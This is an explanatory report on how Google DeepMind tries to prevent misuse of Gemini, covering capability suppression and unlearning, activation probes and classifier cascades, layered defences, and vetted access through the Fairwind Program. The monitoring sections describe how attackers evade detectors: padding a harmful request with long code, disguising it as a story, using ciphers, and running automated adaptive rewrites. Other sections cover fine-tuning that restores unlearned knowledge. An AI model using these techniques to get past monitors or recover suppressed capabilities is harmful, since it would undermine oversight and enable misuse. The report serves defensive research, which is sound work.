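Refusal training leaves dangerous knowledge in a model's weights, whereas capability suppression changes the model so that it cannot give a useful answer even when it does not refuse. If suppression worked perfectly, jailbreaking Gemini for help with a pathogen would be no more useful than jailbreaking a model trained without any virology texts.

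Shah and colleagues' gold standard for suppressing a capability is that restoring it should be about as hard as creating it in a model that never had it. Researchers often call the field unlearning, but the paper prefers the broader term "suppression" because a method that only makes a capability harder to restore would still reduce the risk.

### What it costs to restore a capability

The gold standard can be written as a ratio:

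restoration ratio = cost of restoring the capability to the suppressed model ÷ cost of creating it in a similar model that never had it

To measure how thoroughly a capability has been removed, researchers could train two models of the same size, one on everything and one on the same data without virology, and then suppress virology in the first. They would fine-tune both on the same virology texts until each matched the first model's test score from before the suppression, and compare how much training each needed. An attacker will look for the training settings that work fastest, so the researchers should try several and count only the fastest run for each model.

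Suppose the model that never learned virology needs 100 million tokens of fine-tuning text and the suppressed one needs 4 million. The ratio is 0.04, so the suppressed model probably still had most of the knowledge. A ratio of 1 would meet the gold standard. But if fine-tuning cost $2 per million tokens (also an invented figure), meeting that standard would only raise the attacker's bill from $8 to $200. The ratio is therefore a good measure of whether the capability is gone, but not of whether anyone would be deterred.

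### Filtering the training data

The most direct method is to keep dangerous material out of the training data. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch on 550 billion tokens, some with filtering and some without. Their first filter used a list of terms, such as "pathogen", that another language model had extracted from about 24,000 documents on risky biology. It flagged documents containing at least two of these terms, about 8% of the total. The stronger version of the filtering removed every flagged document. In the weaker version, a small classifier reviewed the flagged documents in the last phase of training and kept about half of them. Filtering used less than 1% as much computing power as training.

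The team then tested the models on a public set of questions about risky biology. Always choosing the longest answer gets 46% of the original multiple-choice questions right, so the team removed the questions that other models could guess from the options alone and added a version in which the model never sees the options side by side. On that version, the filtered models did no better than chance. Their performance on unrelated subjects did not measurably drop.

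The filtered models also withstood 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on about 300 million tokens of risky biology, more than ten times as much as the best safeguards added after training could withstand. But this fine-tuning took only 17 hours on two graphics processors, which would cost about $100 at an assumed rental price of $3 per processor-hour.

O'Brien and colleagues think the real obstacle for an attacker is getting the data. The set of documents and test questions they used had cost its creators more than $200,000, and a dangerous collection might need scarcer expertise. Their argument is plausible for knowledge that few people have written down, but less convincing for published papers, which AI agents could probably help an attacker collect.

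Filtering also fails if the attacker supplies the missing knowledge. When the team gave the filtered models a relevant passage, the models answered questions about it well. Circuit Breakers, the rerouting method that adaptive jailbreaks later defeated, blocked such answers, and combining it with filtering gave the best protection overall. No combination withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the passage.

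Filtering training data more finely can remove more of a dangerous capability for the same damage to other capabilities. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed individual tokens instead of whole documents, since a mostly harmless article may contain a few dangerous sentences. They used medicine as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge and tried to preserve biology. With token filtering, their largest model, which had 1.8 billion weights, predicted medical text only as well as a model trained on unfiltered data with 1/7,000 of the computing power, compared with about 1/30 for document filtering.

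Restoring medical knowledge to the token-filtered model took 13 times as many tokens as restoring it to a model that had unlearned it after training. The document-filtered model took only 1.5 times as many, a far smaller advantage than in *Deep Ignorance*. A model can learn a lot from the small amount of material a filter misses, and O'Brien's team deliberately filtered too much, while Rathi and Radford balanced missed documents against wrongly removed ones. This is one likely reason for the difference, though the tests differed in several ways.

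### Gradient routing

*Gradient Routing* (Cloud et al., 2024) introduced a method meant to remove a dangerous capability even when some of the dangerous training data has not been identified. The developer reserves a small part of the network for the dangerous subject, trains the model so that knowledge of the subject collects there, and then deletes that part.

In ordinary training, each text produces a gradient, a number for every weight that indicates how changing the weight would affect the model's error. Gradient routing multiplies it by a mask:

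new weight = old weight − learning rate × mask × gradient

Suppose the model reads a text about virology. A shared weight is 0.50 and a reserved weight is 0.20. Both have a gradient of 0.4, and the learning rate is 0.1. The shared weight has a mask of 0, so it stays at 0.50, while the reserved weight has a mask of 1 and falls to 0.16. After millions of such steps, the developer sets all the reserved weights to zero.

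*Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) adds a rule for clearly harmless texts. The model reads them with the reserved weights switched off, so the rest of the network learns to manage without those weights. Unlabelled texts go through ordinary training. Once the reserved weights have begun to specialise, the model relies mainly on them to process any virology in the unlabelled texts, so most of the learning from it happens there rather than across the whole network. This effect is known as absorption.

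The team measured this leak with a small model trained on children's stories in English and Spanish, with Spanish as the subject to remove. In one run, 144 million Spanish tokens were unlabeled. After the deletion, the model knew as much Spanish as an ordinary model would have learned from 965,000 tokens, or 0.7% of the unlabeled total. With filtering, the model would have learned from all 144 million. The leak also shrank as the models grew, although the largest in this test had only 64 million weights.

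They then removed biology from a model with 254 million weights trained on Wikipedia. Restoring it took 92 million tokens of biology, as many as it took to teach biology to a model whose training data had excluded biology, medicine, chemistry and environmental science. If that filtered model stands in for one that never had the capability, the restoration ratio is 1. The method required about 5% more computing power for the same general ability.

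In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) studied subjects closer to the dangers Google worries about. They gave a model of 800 million weights separate removable modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and a rare programming language. When only half the training data had labels, the model with its modules removed predicted text on those subjects as well as an ordinary model 60% of the way through training. A model trained on filtered data did as well as an ordinary model 85% of the way through. The 60% figure partly reflects general language ability, since much of what a small model learns from a virology paper is how English works. In a separate test with full labels, the method's results stayed close to those of filtering in models of up to 5 billion weights.

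These results are promising, but the models are far smaller than Gemini, and Roland and colleagues tested restoration with only about half a million tokens. They also don't know whether later post-training would weaken the separation. Shilov's team used a simpler design than many modern models, which send each token to a few of many specialised sub-networks, or experts. *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (2026) adapts the idea to the expert-based design by moving hazardous knowledge into experts that the developer can remove.

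### Unlearning after training

Unlearning is the cheapest method to try because it starts from a finished model. A simple version trains the model to do badly on dangerous texts while still doing well on harmless ones, by minimising:

L = L_harmless − L_dangerous

Each term on the right is the model's average error in predicting that kind of text. Training can reduce L by making dangerous answers unlikely, even if the underlying knowledge remains. RMU (Representation Misdirection for Unlearning), a common benchmark for newer methods, instead pushes the model's activations in a random direction when it processes dangerous text and is designed to leave them unchanged on other text.

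Critics say both approaches hide knowledge instead of deleting it. In *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, Deeb and Roger (2024) fine-tuned models on some of the facts they had been trained to unlearn, then tested them on others that could not be guessed from the first set. The models recovered 88% of the accuracy they had before unlearning. Since the fine-tuning data didn't contain the answers, the information must still have been in the weights.

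*Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (Lee, Foote and colleagues, 2025) shows why a model's answers cannot establish whether a capability has been removed. The researchers trained one model on English and Korean and another on English only, then trained the bilingual model to imitate the English-only one until their outputs were almost identical. When they fine-tuned both on Korean, the bilingual model relearned it much faster than the English-only model learned it. A third model, which started from random weights and was trained to imitate the same outputs, learned Korean about as slowly as the English-only one.

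This suggests a remedy: unlearn the capability, then train a fresh model to imitate the result, a process known as distillation. The fresh model copies the behaviour without inheriting the hidden knowledge. Since training a fresh model is expensive, Lee and colleagues also tried damaging the unlearned model and repairing it by distillation:

damaged weight = (1 − α) × unlearned weight + α × β × random number

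Setting α to 0 leaves the model unchanged, while setting both α and β to 1 restarts it from random weights. At the strongest setting tested, the model was as hard to retrain as a perfectly filtered one and took 60–80% as much computing power to produce. In a more realistic trial on Gemma 2, a small open-weight model from Google, the method made knowledge of risky biology and hacking harder to restore, but the model's score on a broad test of knowledge fell by 4.88% on average. The team attributes the drop to a short repair phase, which used text equal to 0.015% of the original training data.

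The newest approach starts suppressing the subject while the model is still being trained. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) filtered medical documents out of the training data. After every 50 ordinary training steps, they used some of the removed documents for one step in the opposite direction, which made the model worse at predicting them. The table compares their largest model with the Wikipedia experiment.

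| Experiment | Method | Tokens needed to restore the subject | Ratio to the filtered model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shilov and colleagues: biology, 254 million weights | Strict data filtering | 92 million | 1 |
| | Gradient routing | 92 million | 1 |
| | RMU | 13 million | 0.14 |
| Glarou and Jaggi: medicine, 1.03 billion weights | Data filtering | 0.10 million | 1 |
| | Filtering, then RMU | 0.15 million | 1.5 |
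| | Filtering, with suppression during training | 2.09 million | 20 |

A ratio of 20 far exceeds the gold standard, since the suppressed model is harder to retrain on the material than a model that never learned it. Yet 2.09 million tokens is only about the length of 20 novels, and 0.010% of the model's training data. The token counts in the two experiments are not comparable, because the models, texts and targets differed. Matching the original model's predictions of medical papers is also easier than matching its medical ability. Even after an attack eight times as long, the suppressed model was still worse at medical questions than the filtered one. Still, Glarou and Jaggi acknowledge that a small absolute amount of training undid every method they tested.

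### Why partial suppression can help behind an API

Shah and colleagues accept that researchers dispute whether any unlearning method truly removes knowledge. They still think unlearning could help with closed models, because the easiest attacks for restoring knowledge require changing the model's weights, which API customers normally cannot do.

Suppression would also limit the damage from a jailbreak, because an attacker would have to overcome it as well as the model's refusal. UK AISI's jailbreaks of commercial systems produced answers of nearly full quality, but the same jailbreak against a suppressed model might produce a confused or incomplete one. Suppression would not always work, since researchers have recovered unlearned information with jailbreaks and even with reworded questions.

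A fine-tuning API weakens this argument. An attacker trying to undo RMU in the Wikipedia experiment would have to upload 13 million tokens of biology, which the company could notice. Honest customers may be the bigger problem, because they could undo the suppression by accident. When O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned models on ordinary Wikipedia text, Circuit Breakers quickly stopped working, while the filtered models still lacked the dangerous knowledge. A company relying on suppression added after training would therefore need to retest it on every customised model.

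If someone steals the weights or the developer publishes them, only a method that comes close to the gold standard helps much. Such a method could even support an inability case.

### The cost to biology and security work

Dangerous biological knowledge overlaps with what vaccine developers need to know. According to Shilov and colleagues, the classifier from *Deep Ignorance* catches 98% of hazardous documents, but only 44% of the documents it flags are hazardous. For every 1,000 documents it removed, 560 would be harmless, and it would miss about nine dangerous ones. A better classifier would remove fewer harmless documents, but some documents are useful for both vaccine development and misuse.

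The measured damage to neighbouring subjects is moderate. Rathi and Radford wanted to preserve biology knowledge in their token-filtered model, which did slightly worse at biology and no worse at other sciences. In Glarou and Jaggi's largest model, suppression during training raised the error on biology questions by 0.59, compared with 0.44 for filtering alone and 1.13 for filtering followed by RMU. A small group, such as virologists, could lose much more than these averages suggest. A company could keep a second, unsuppressed model for vetted users.

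Dangerous cybersecurity skills are probably harder to separate from useful ones. Roland and colleagues removed what their model had learned from research papers on security, but a model can also find flaws by reading code and reasoning about what it does. Removing that ability would probably make the model worse at writing and repairing software. Roland and colleagues acknowledge that clean separation may be impossible when a dangerous capability overlaps heavily with a useful one. Google built Gemini 4 Argon partly to find and fix flaws, so suppressing the capability would defeat much of the model's purpose.

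### Whether Google suppresses capabilities in Gemini

Google does not appear to have said that it uses data filtering, gradient routing or unlearning to remove dangerous capabilities from Gemini. The 2025 paper discusses these methods as research and warns that complete removal might harm legitimate uses too much to be practical. Alexander Matt Turner, one of the paper's main contributors, also co-wrote *Gradient Routing* and *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*.

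Google does more routine filtering of its training data. Rathi and Radford list Google DeepMind among the laboratories that use basic filtering for safety. O'Brien and colleagues found that developers who mentioned filtering out harmful content, including Google's Gemma team, did not explain precisely what they had removed or how well the filtering worked.

Routine filtering may do little against severe misuse. Filtering out toxic text, for example, does not reliably stop a model from producing it, and O'Brien's team suspects this is because toxicity is a tendency that requires no precise knowledge. A laboratory protocol does require precise knowledge, so a filter has to target that knowledge specifically. Whatever Google removed from the data before training Argon, the model still had enough biological knowledge that Google could not rule out that it had reached the CBRN threshold.

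Some developers of specialised biological models do filter training data for this purpose. The developers of Evo 2, a model of DNA, excluded the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group that includes humans, animals and plants. According to *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026), nobody had yet tested how well this safeguard resists tampering in such models. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) still treats weapons-related data filters and tamper-resistant unlearning as research priorities.

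Filtering training data also fits poorly with Google's strategy, because the company waits for test results before adding costly safeguards, and filtering has to happen before there is a model to test. Google could use the previous model's results as a warning. For example, Deep Think's CBRN alert in August 2025 gave it a reason to consider filtering the data for later models. Unlearning fits the strategy better because Google can apply it after testing, but it gives the weakest protection.

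Gradient routing might avoid this problem. Google could train one model with a removable virology module, test it with and without the module, then decide which version to release. It would still have to choose the subjects in advance and accept some loss of efficiency. It would also be working at a far larger scale than the published experiments. The largest, in *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (2026), used a 32-billion-weight model that had already finished pre-training, and it targeted unwanted behaviour instead of dangerous knowledge.

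## Classifiers and activation probes that watch Gemini's conversations

Gemini's weights still contain dangerous knowledge and its refusals can fail, so Google also monitors for people trying to extract that knowledge. The monitoring combines a detector, which estimates whether a user is attempting misuse, with a response meant to stop the attempt from succeeding.

A detector can check the user's latest prompt, the conversation so far, or a draft answer before the user sees it. Context helps because a question about a factory's control software is more suspicious after ten questions about sabotaging factories. But longer texts take more computation to process, and checking a user's past conversations raises privacy concerns.

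### Four kinds of detector

An activation probe is a small classifier that reads a model's activations. Gemini already computes these to answer, so the probe adds only its own arithmetic. Shah and colleagues write that developers can easily retrain a probe on better data or adjust how strict it is while it is in use.

A custom classifier is a separate language model that the developer has fine-tuned to estimate the probability of harm. It has to process the conversation itself, so it is slower and more expensive than a probe. It also takes longer to update, but it can learn more complicated distinctions.

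A prompted language model needs no special training. The developer gives a general model, such as Gemini Flash, a written description of misuse and asks whether a conversation fits it. The model can consider any text and reason before it decides, but both add cost and delay, and smaller models make more mistakes. Checking every conversation with a model as capable as the one being monitored could double the cost of the service, according to *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026).

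Human reviewers are much slower than any of these, but they may be harder to exploit, since a single universal jailbreak can work on a language model repeatedly. Companies that make DNA to order already use software to flag orders that resemble a controlled pathogen and have staff review the near matches.

Google also offers some of these tools to businesses that build on Gemini. Google Cloud's *Safety (Responsible AI)* describes adjustable filters that check Gemini's answers, but not users' prompts, for categories such as dangerous content. For more demanding uses, it suggests filtering with a second call to Gemini Flash or Flash-Lite, and says that misses are "extremely rare". But in Google DeepMind's own tests, Gemini 2.5 Flash missed 8.6% of short, undisguised hacking requests and Flash-Lite missed 11.4%.

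### Google DeepMind's probes

Kramár and colleagues at Google DeepMind built probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks in prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash. Attackers' requests resemble those of defenders and, to some extent, ordinary programming questions.

The team collected activations from a layer halfway through the model and trained the probes on about 3,200 labelled examples. The simplest design, a linear probe, gives each token a score and takes the average:

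score = (1/n) × Σ (w · x_j)

Here n is the number of tokens, x_j is the list of activations for token j, and w is a list of learned weights of the same length. The dot means multiplying each activation by its weight and adding up the results. Training adjusts w so that attacks score high and other prompts score low. The probe flags any prompt whose score exceeds a threshold.

The stronger designs pass the activations through a small neural network first and combine the token scores in other ways. The table compares Gemini 2.5 Flash, acting as a prompted classifier, with the design the team selected for further experiments.

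| Test | Selected probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary coding requests wrongly flagged | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| Innocent security questions wrongly flagged | 6.7% | 14.1% |
| Plain attack requests missed | 8.6% | 8.6% |
| Attacks that build up over several turns, missed | 26.3% | 13.5% |
| Attacks using known jailbreaks, missed | 2.4% | 8.7% |
| Attacks rewritten as part of a story, missed | 42.5% | 20.7% |

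The probe did about as well as Flash on plain attacks at less than one ten-thousandth of the cost. It did much worse on attacks that built up gradually, perhaps because only 41 training examples were of this kind.

Which detector is better depends on how much missed attacks matter compared with false alarms. The team's main measure weighted a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as a miss, and Flash had the lower weighted error, 2.04% against the probe's 2.64%. When the team cut the weight of misses to a fifth of its original value and reset the probe's threshold to match, the probe had the lower error, 0.88% against 1.32%. It then wrongly flagged only 0.2% of ordinary coding requests but missed 16.7% of plain attacks, about twice as many as before. Choosing a threshold is therefore partly a decision about how much misuse to tolerate.

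Google has since deployed probes against cyber misuse in public versions of Gemini, and Kramár and colleagues say their findings informed that work.

### Finding a harmful request in a million tokens

Gemini 2.5 Flash can process about a million tokens at once, so an attacker can hide a short request among several software projects. Kramár and colleagues built such prompts by inserting harmful requests before, after or between large blocks of code. Probes trained only on short prompts often failed to detect the harmful requests.

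For example, suppose a harmful request has 100 tokens that each score +5, while innocent tokens each score −1. If the prompt also contains 100 innocent tokens, the average is +2, and a probe with a threshold of 0 flags it. If the attacker adds code until the prompt has 900,000 tokens, the average falls almost to −1 and the probe lets it through, even though the harmful request has not changed.

The selected probe instead calculates an average for every run of ten consecutive tokens, giving more weight to the more relevant tokens, and uses the highest average. In the example, that average is +5 for both prompts.

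However, taking the highest score gives a long innocent prompt many more chances to cause a false alarm. If one innocent run in a million scored above the threshold, and the runs were independent, a prompt with 900,000 of them would set off the alarm 59% of the time. The team's results show both problems:

| Detector | Long attacks missed | Long innocent prompts wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, average of all tokens | 99.1% | 0.5% |
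| Attention probe, average weighted by relevance | 87.9% | 0.0% |
| Linear probe, highest moving average | 1.7% | 13.6% |
| Selected probe | 3.0% | 1.2% |
| Attention probe, also trained on long prompts | 1.3% | 1.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6.1% | 0.7% |

Training on long prompts also works, but it cost 22 times as much as training on short ones because the activations for so many tokens do not fit in the processors' memory. The selected design performs nearly as well without that expense, which matters if Google wants to retrain its probes often. The team also tried about 2,500 designs using AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites programs to improve them. The best of these designs performed about as well as the selected probe.

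### When misuse is one request in a million

Even a very accurate detector mostly flags innocent requests if misuse is rare. Suppose one request in a million is an attempt at severe misuse, and a detector catches 99% of these while wrongly flagging 0.1% of the rest. Among 100 million requests, the detector catches 99 of the 100 attempts. It also flags about 100,000 innocent requests, so only about one flag in 1,000 is correct.

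The general formula is:

share of flags that are genuine = p × h / (p × h + (1 − p) × f)

where p is the share of requests that are misuse, h is the share of misuse that the detector catches, and f is the share of innocent requests that it flags. When p is tiny, f determines almost everything. Raising h from 99% to 100% would catch one more attacker in this example and barely change the proportion. For half the flags to be genuine, f would have to fall to about one in a million.

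The selected probe is far from that level. If it performed as it did on plain attacks and ordinary coding requests, it would catch 91 of the 100 attempts and flag 700,000 innocent requests, or about 7,700 for each attempt caught. Google could make the probe flag fewer requests, but it would then miss more attacks.

It would also be hard to verify that a detector raised only one false alarm per million innocent prompts. The team's largest set of innocent test prompts contained 33,132. A detector that flagged none of them could still have a false-alarm rate as high as about one in 11,000, at the usual 95% confidence level. Confirming the lower rate would take millions of ordinary requests that Google knew were innocent.

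Human reviewers cannot check this many flags. Spending two minutes on each of the 100,000 false alarms in the first example would take about 3,300 hours and expose many innocent conversations to a stranger. Attackers who make many requests are easier to identify, because patterns across an account give stronger evidence than one prompt.

### Passing doubtful cases to a larger model

A cascade reduces both the cost and the number of false alarms by using a cheap detector first. Kramár and colleagues gave their probe two thresholds. The cascade accepts a prompt that scores below the lower one, flags a prompt that scores above the upper one, and sends anything in between to a language model. The total cost is:

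total cost = N × (c_probe + d × c_model)

where N is the number of requests, d is the share that go to the language model, and the two c's are the costs of one check by the probe and one by the model.

Suppose the language model costs $0.001 per check and the probe costs one ten-thousandth of that. Checking 100 million requests with the language model alone would cost $100,000. The probe could check them all for $10, and sending the doubtful 8% to the language model would add $8,000, so the cascade would cost $8,010. Making the probe cheaper would save at most $10, while halving the number of doubtful cases would save $4,000.

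The 8% figure comes from the team's tests, where sending that share of prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash brought the overall error below that of either detector alone, although the uncertainty was large. The team also reports that a cascade can beat Flash alone at about one-fiftieth of its cost. In the example, a cost that low would mean sending only about 2% of requests to Flash, so the 8% and one-fiftieth figures probably describe different settings.

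OpenAI's *Technical report Research Preview of gpt oss safeguard* describes a similar arrangement, in which small, fast classifiers select what a slower reasoning model examines. In some cases, the slower model runs in the background so that the user does not have to wait. OpenAI can still intervene if that model detects something unsafe, but the user may have read part of a harmful answer by then.

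### Blocking, steering or switching models

The simplest response to a flagged request is to end the conversation or replace the answer with a fixed refusal. Attackers find it hard to argue with either one, but when most flags are false, both also deny many innocent people an answer.

A gentler response is to steer the model by inserting text into the prompt that suggests it should probably refuse. The model can still help if the request turns out to be innocent. The developer can also have a language model rewrite the answer without the harmful parts. However, steering relies on the judgement of a model that an attacker may already have jailbroken, and it doesn't help if the model was going to refuse anyway.

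The developer can also pass the user to a weaker model. Shah and colleagues see this as a way to learn how attackers behave, because the conversation continues. This approach works only if the weaker model cannot contribute to large-scale harm and attackers do not react to the switch. An attacker who notices that the answers got worse could work out which request caused the switch and reword it.

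It would make sense to match the response to the strength of the evidence, for instance by steering the model when a probe is unsure and blocking the answer when a second detector agrees. The right choice also depends on the subject, because a refusal delays a programmer, while a detailed answer about making a pathogen more transmissible could do irreversible harm.

Fine-tuning APIs need other responses, such as rejecting a customer's training data or mixing in examples of refusals so that the customised model still refuses harmful requests.

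### What Google added for Argon

According to Punto Informatico, Gemini 4 Argon's safeguards screen each request and also use internal components to look for disguised ones. These components are presumably activation probes. The probes that Kramár and colleagues tested read only the model's input, so they can miss a prompt that looks innocent but leads to a dangerous answer. Argon also has a layer that follows the model's reasoning and can stop a conversation partway through, which gives Google another chance to catch such an answer as it develops.

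Running an attention probe while the model writes its answer need not take much computation. Kramár and colleagues show that the probe can keep running totals and add each new token to them, instead of recalculating over the whole conversation every time. The total computation then grows in proportion to the length of the text rather than its square. But stopping an answer partway does not take back what the user has already seen, so the detector has to react before the answer reaches its useful part.

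### Whether the layers fail together

The case for defence in depth depends on how far the layers fail on different attacks. If each of two layers misses 10% of attacks and they fail independently, both miss only 1%:

0.10 × 0.10 = 0.01

If the layers' misses aren't independent, the second number has to be the second layer's miss rate on attacks that got past the first. Suppose 5% of attacks use a cipher that neither layer can read, and each layer independently misses about 5.3% of the others. Each layer then misses 10% of all attacks. Together they miss every attack that uses the cipher and about 0.3% of the others, for a total of 5.3%, more than five times the 1% they would miss if all their misses were independent. Once attackers learn about the cipher and all use it, the two layers stop no attacks.

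The tests on Gemini give some support to both sides. The selected probe caught more known jailbreaks than Flash, while Flash caught more attacks hidden in stories, so their weaknesses differ. But both did far worse on the stories than on plain requests. Even if they failed independently within each group, 8.8% of the stories would get past both, compared with 0.7% of the plain requests. The probe also reads the activations of Gemini 2.5 Flash, the same model used as the prompted classifier, so a disguise that keeps Flash from detecting what a user wants could get past both.

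The multiplication also assumes that every request goes through both layers and that either can block it. In a cascade, an attack that the probe classifies as harmless with high confidence never reaches the language model. Running both detectors on every request would catch more attacks, but it would take slightly more compute than running the language model alone and would combine the false alarms of both.

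The 2025 paper gave probes with Circuit Breakers as an example of a combination whose benefit had not been measured. Later work has measured some other combinations. The cascade of Kramár and colleagues made fewer weighted errors than either of its parts, as described above, but that measurement did not test the cascade against people trying to break it.

In a separate experiment, the team had a language model rewrite 100 cyberattack requests to get past both a monitor and the target model's own refusals. An attempt succeeded only if the monitor raised no flag and the answer was at least as harmful as one from a version of Gemini without safety training. The success rate for single attempts was 20% at first and 26% after AlphaEvolve improved the attacker's instructions. Letting the attacker learn from its failures helped less than repeating the first attempt, which suggests that an attacker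 needs persistence more than skill. Kramár and colleagues acknowledge that their methods do not significantly reduce the success of adaptive attacks.

Anthropic's researchers obtained a more encouraging result for CBRN misuse in *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026). Their layered system, which includes probes, added only an eighth as much computation as a two-stage cascade without probes. In more than 1,700 hours of attacks, no tester found a universal jailbreak that consistently drew detailed answers to all the target questions. The system was also the most robust the researchers evaluated, judged by how often testers found weaknesses and how quickly they found the first.

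This is good evidence that combining layers can make an attack much harder, even for people who adapt to the defence. But UK AISI announced its automated jailbreaking technique the following month. An automated search can keep going until it finds a disguise that defeats every layer at once, and the layers' average miss rates are little help in predicting how long that will take. For each kind of disguise, developers could publish how many of the attacks that get past one layer the next layer stops. This would give an estimate of how much each layer adds.

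## The Fairwind Program and account checks: who gets access

A classifier cannot distinguish a hospital engineer from a criminal who sends the same request. Vetted access adds information about who is asking and why. Google DeepMind based much of the design on the customer checks that banks have long had to do.

### Rules borrowed from banking

The design in the 2025 paper starts with a policy on permitted uses. The developer uses threat modelling and weighs drawbacks against benefits to decide which purposes justify access to a dual-use capability. An applicant then submits a statement of intended use for review. Many universities already require this of researchers whose experiments could also serve a harmful purpose.

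The identity checks follow the banking rules known as "know your customer". US banks must form a "reasonable belief" that they know who each customer is, for instance by asking for government-issued ID and checking lists of known or suspected terrorists. For riskier customers, they may also find out who ultimately owns a company, search the press for reports of wrongdoing and review past transactions. An AI developer could run similar checks, reviewing a person's past queries instead of transactions.

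Someone can pass these checks and then use the model for another purpose, so the developer also has to keep checking that the use matches the stated purpose. Banks look for sudden jumps in activity, changes in who owns an account, and connections from high-risk countries. Checking for risky locations works only if the developer also bans VPNs, which hide a user's location. Google DeepMind suggests extra controls on fine-tuning, such as having an internal team examine a customer's training data first, and penalties for people who jailbreak the model or let others use their account.

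US banks must report transactions of more than $10,000 in a day, and some customers avoid this by splitting their payments across several days or banks. Lawmakers made the splitting itself a crime. An AI developer can close the accounts it finds, but it can't outlaw splitting. Somebody who spreads a harmful project over several AI companies may break no law until the attack itself, and no single company will see the whole project.

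The comparison with banking is also weaker for judging a customer's purpose. A bank can see how much money moved and where it went. When a customer has permission to test its own network, Google may see only some code and a request to find flaws in it, which would look the same if someone else owned the network.

### Two ways of dividing access

The 2025 paper describes two ways to give approved users more access than everyone else. The first is a permission check. Everyone uses the same model, and when someone requests something dangerous, a separate layer checks whether that user has passed review. In the second, the developer runs two models. Ordinary users get one that lacks the dangerous capability because the developer filtered its training data or used unlearning. Approved users reach the full model through a separate, secured connection.

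A permission check lets many more people use the full model, but it will also demand identification from people who have done nothing unusual. Suppose a million honest users each send 100 requests a month, and the detector wrongly flags 0.1% of requests. If the errors are independent, the share of users who meet at least one demand for ID in the first month is:

1 − (1 − 0.001)^100 ≈ 0.095

That is about 95,000 people, and some of them would rather leave than upload a passport. A false alarm still does less damage here than an outright refusal, because an honest user can pass the check and then get the answer. With two models, none of these people would notice anything, but a programmer who needs the full model for an afternoon would have to apply in advance.

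Using two models is safer than a permission check if the suppression works, because the public model has nothing dangerous to reveal. A permission check protects only against requests that the detector recognises. Google DeepMind points out that a simple jailbreak can't get past the check, because the check is separate from the model's own refusals. This is true of a jailbreak that only persuades the model to comply, but a request rewritten to hide it from the detector, for example as a story, might never trigger the check.

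Using two models seems more practical for biology, and a permission check seems more practical for cybersecurity, because dangerous biology is easier to separate from legitimate work than hacking is.

### Who gets into the Fairwind Program

In July 2026, Google limited Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber, a small model for finding and fixing security flaws, to governments and trusted partners, as Tolomia (2026) reported in *Google is launching three new AI models*. This was something of a reversal, since Google Cloud's Francis deSouza had told customers earlier that year not to expect a separate cyber version of Gemini, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Favors General-Purpose Gemini Models Over Cybersecurity‑Specific AI*.

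The Fairwind Program, which opened in September with the newer Gemini 3.8 Flash Cyber, made this restriction a standing arrangement. According to Flynn (2026), in *Proactive cyber defense for governments and enterprises*, the program gives priority to governments and national cyber authorities, operators of critical infrastructure such as hospitals, telecommunications and energy networks, and technology companies whose software many others depend on. Flynn counted more than 650 partners. They include the security companies CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, according to Riley (2026), in *Google's new frontier AI model Gemini 4 Argon goes to cybersecurity defenders*.

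An organisation applies through the team that handles its Google Cloud account. Google then runs a background check, looking at its security history and its record of ethical conduct. Google DeepMind's *Fairwind Program* page sets out what members may do:

- They may use the models for defence and academic research. Permitted dual-use tasks include simulating attacks with authorisation, taking software apart to see how it works, and analysing malware.
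- They may give access only to their own cybersecurity, incident response or penetration testing teams, and they must keep track of which employees use the model and how.
- Each employee must log in individually, with a second factor that resists phishing.
- They may not share, redistribute or sell access.

These rules cover all three parts of the 2025 design, but Google leaves much of the vetting to its members. It checks each organisation, which then decides which employees to trust. This is sensible up to a point, because a hospital knows its own staff far better than Google. But it also means that the safeguards are only as strong as the vetting at the least careful of several hundred organisations.

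Only Google's own teams and Fairwind members may use Argon without its cyber guardrails. Like the two-model design, Fairwind has a separate channel for approved users, but the public version of Argon probably has the same hacking skills, with refusals and monitors limiting their use. An attacker who can defeat those safeguards doesn't need to get into the programme to use those skills.

### What the defenders found

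Google illustrates Argon's value to defenders with work by Wiz, a security firm it owns. Wiz used the model in Scan for Good, which scans critical public infrastructure for serious weaknesses and fixes them for free. *Google says Gemini 4 Argon can find and patch critical software flaws* (Zorz, 2026) reports that Argon found a flaw in hospital software that exposed sensitive personal information and had been missed by earlier frontier models.

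This is good evidence that early access can help defenders, since hospitals are better off if Wiz finds such a flaw before a criminal does. It is weaker evidence for the vetting programme, because Google could have let Wiz use the model without admitting any outside organisations. The discovery doesn't show what the 650 partners gained or whether 13 days was long enough for them. Zorz notes that Google also did not name the software or say whether anybody had patched it.

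Wiz also compared Argon with Gemini 3.8 Flash Cyber on live web systems, without giving either model the source code. Argon was better at mapping the systems, finding weaknesses and proving that they were exploitable. Defenders want these skills for testing networks, but an intruder who took over a member's account would have access to them too.

Google's published conditions for members appear to have stayed the same after it opened Argon to the public on 13 October, but the benefit of membership changed. Until then, members had a powerful model that most of their attackers did not. Afterwards, anyone who paid could use Argon, and members' main remaining privilege was using it without the cyber guardrails.

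Google kept this privilege in place for later models. It released Gemini 4 Neon, a mid-sized model, to paying customers on 18 November and planned to give a security-focused variant to Fairwind members first over the following days, according to TrustList's *Gemini 4 Neon*. This time, the public did not have to wait for the ordinary model while defenders tried it. Fairwind had begun as a way to give defenders a head start, but it was becoming a permanent limit on who may use Gemini's full hacking skills.

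### What an account reveals

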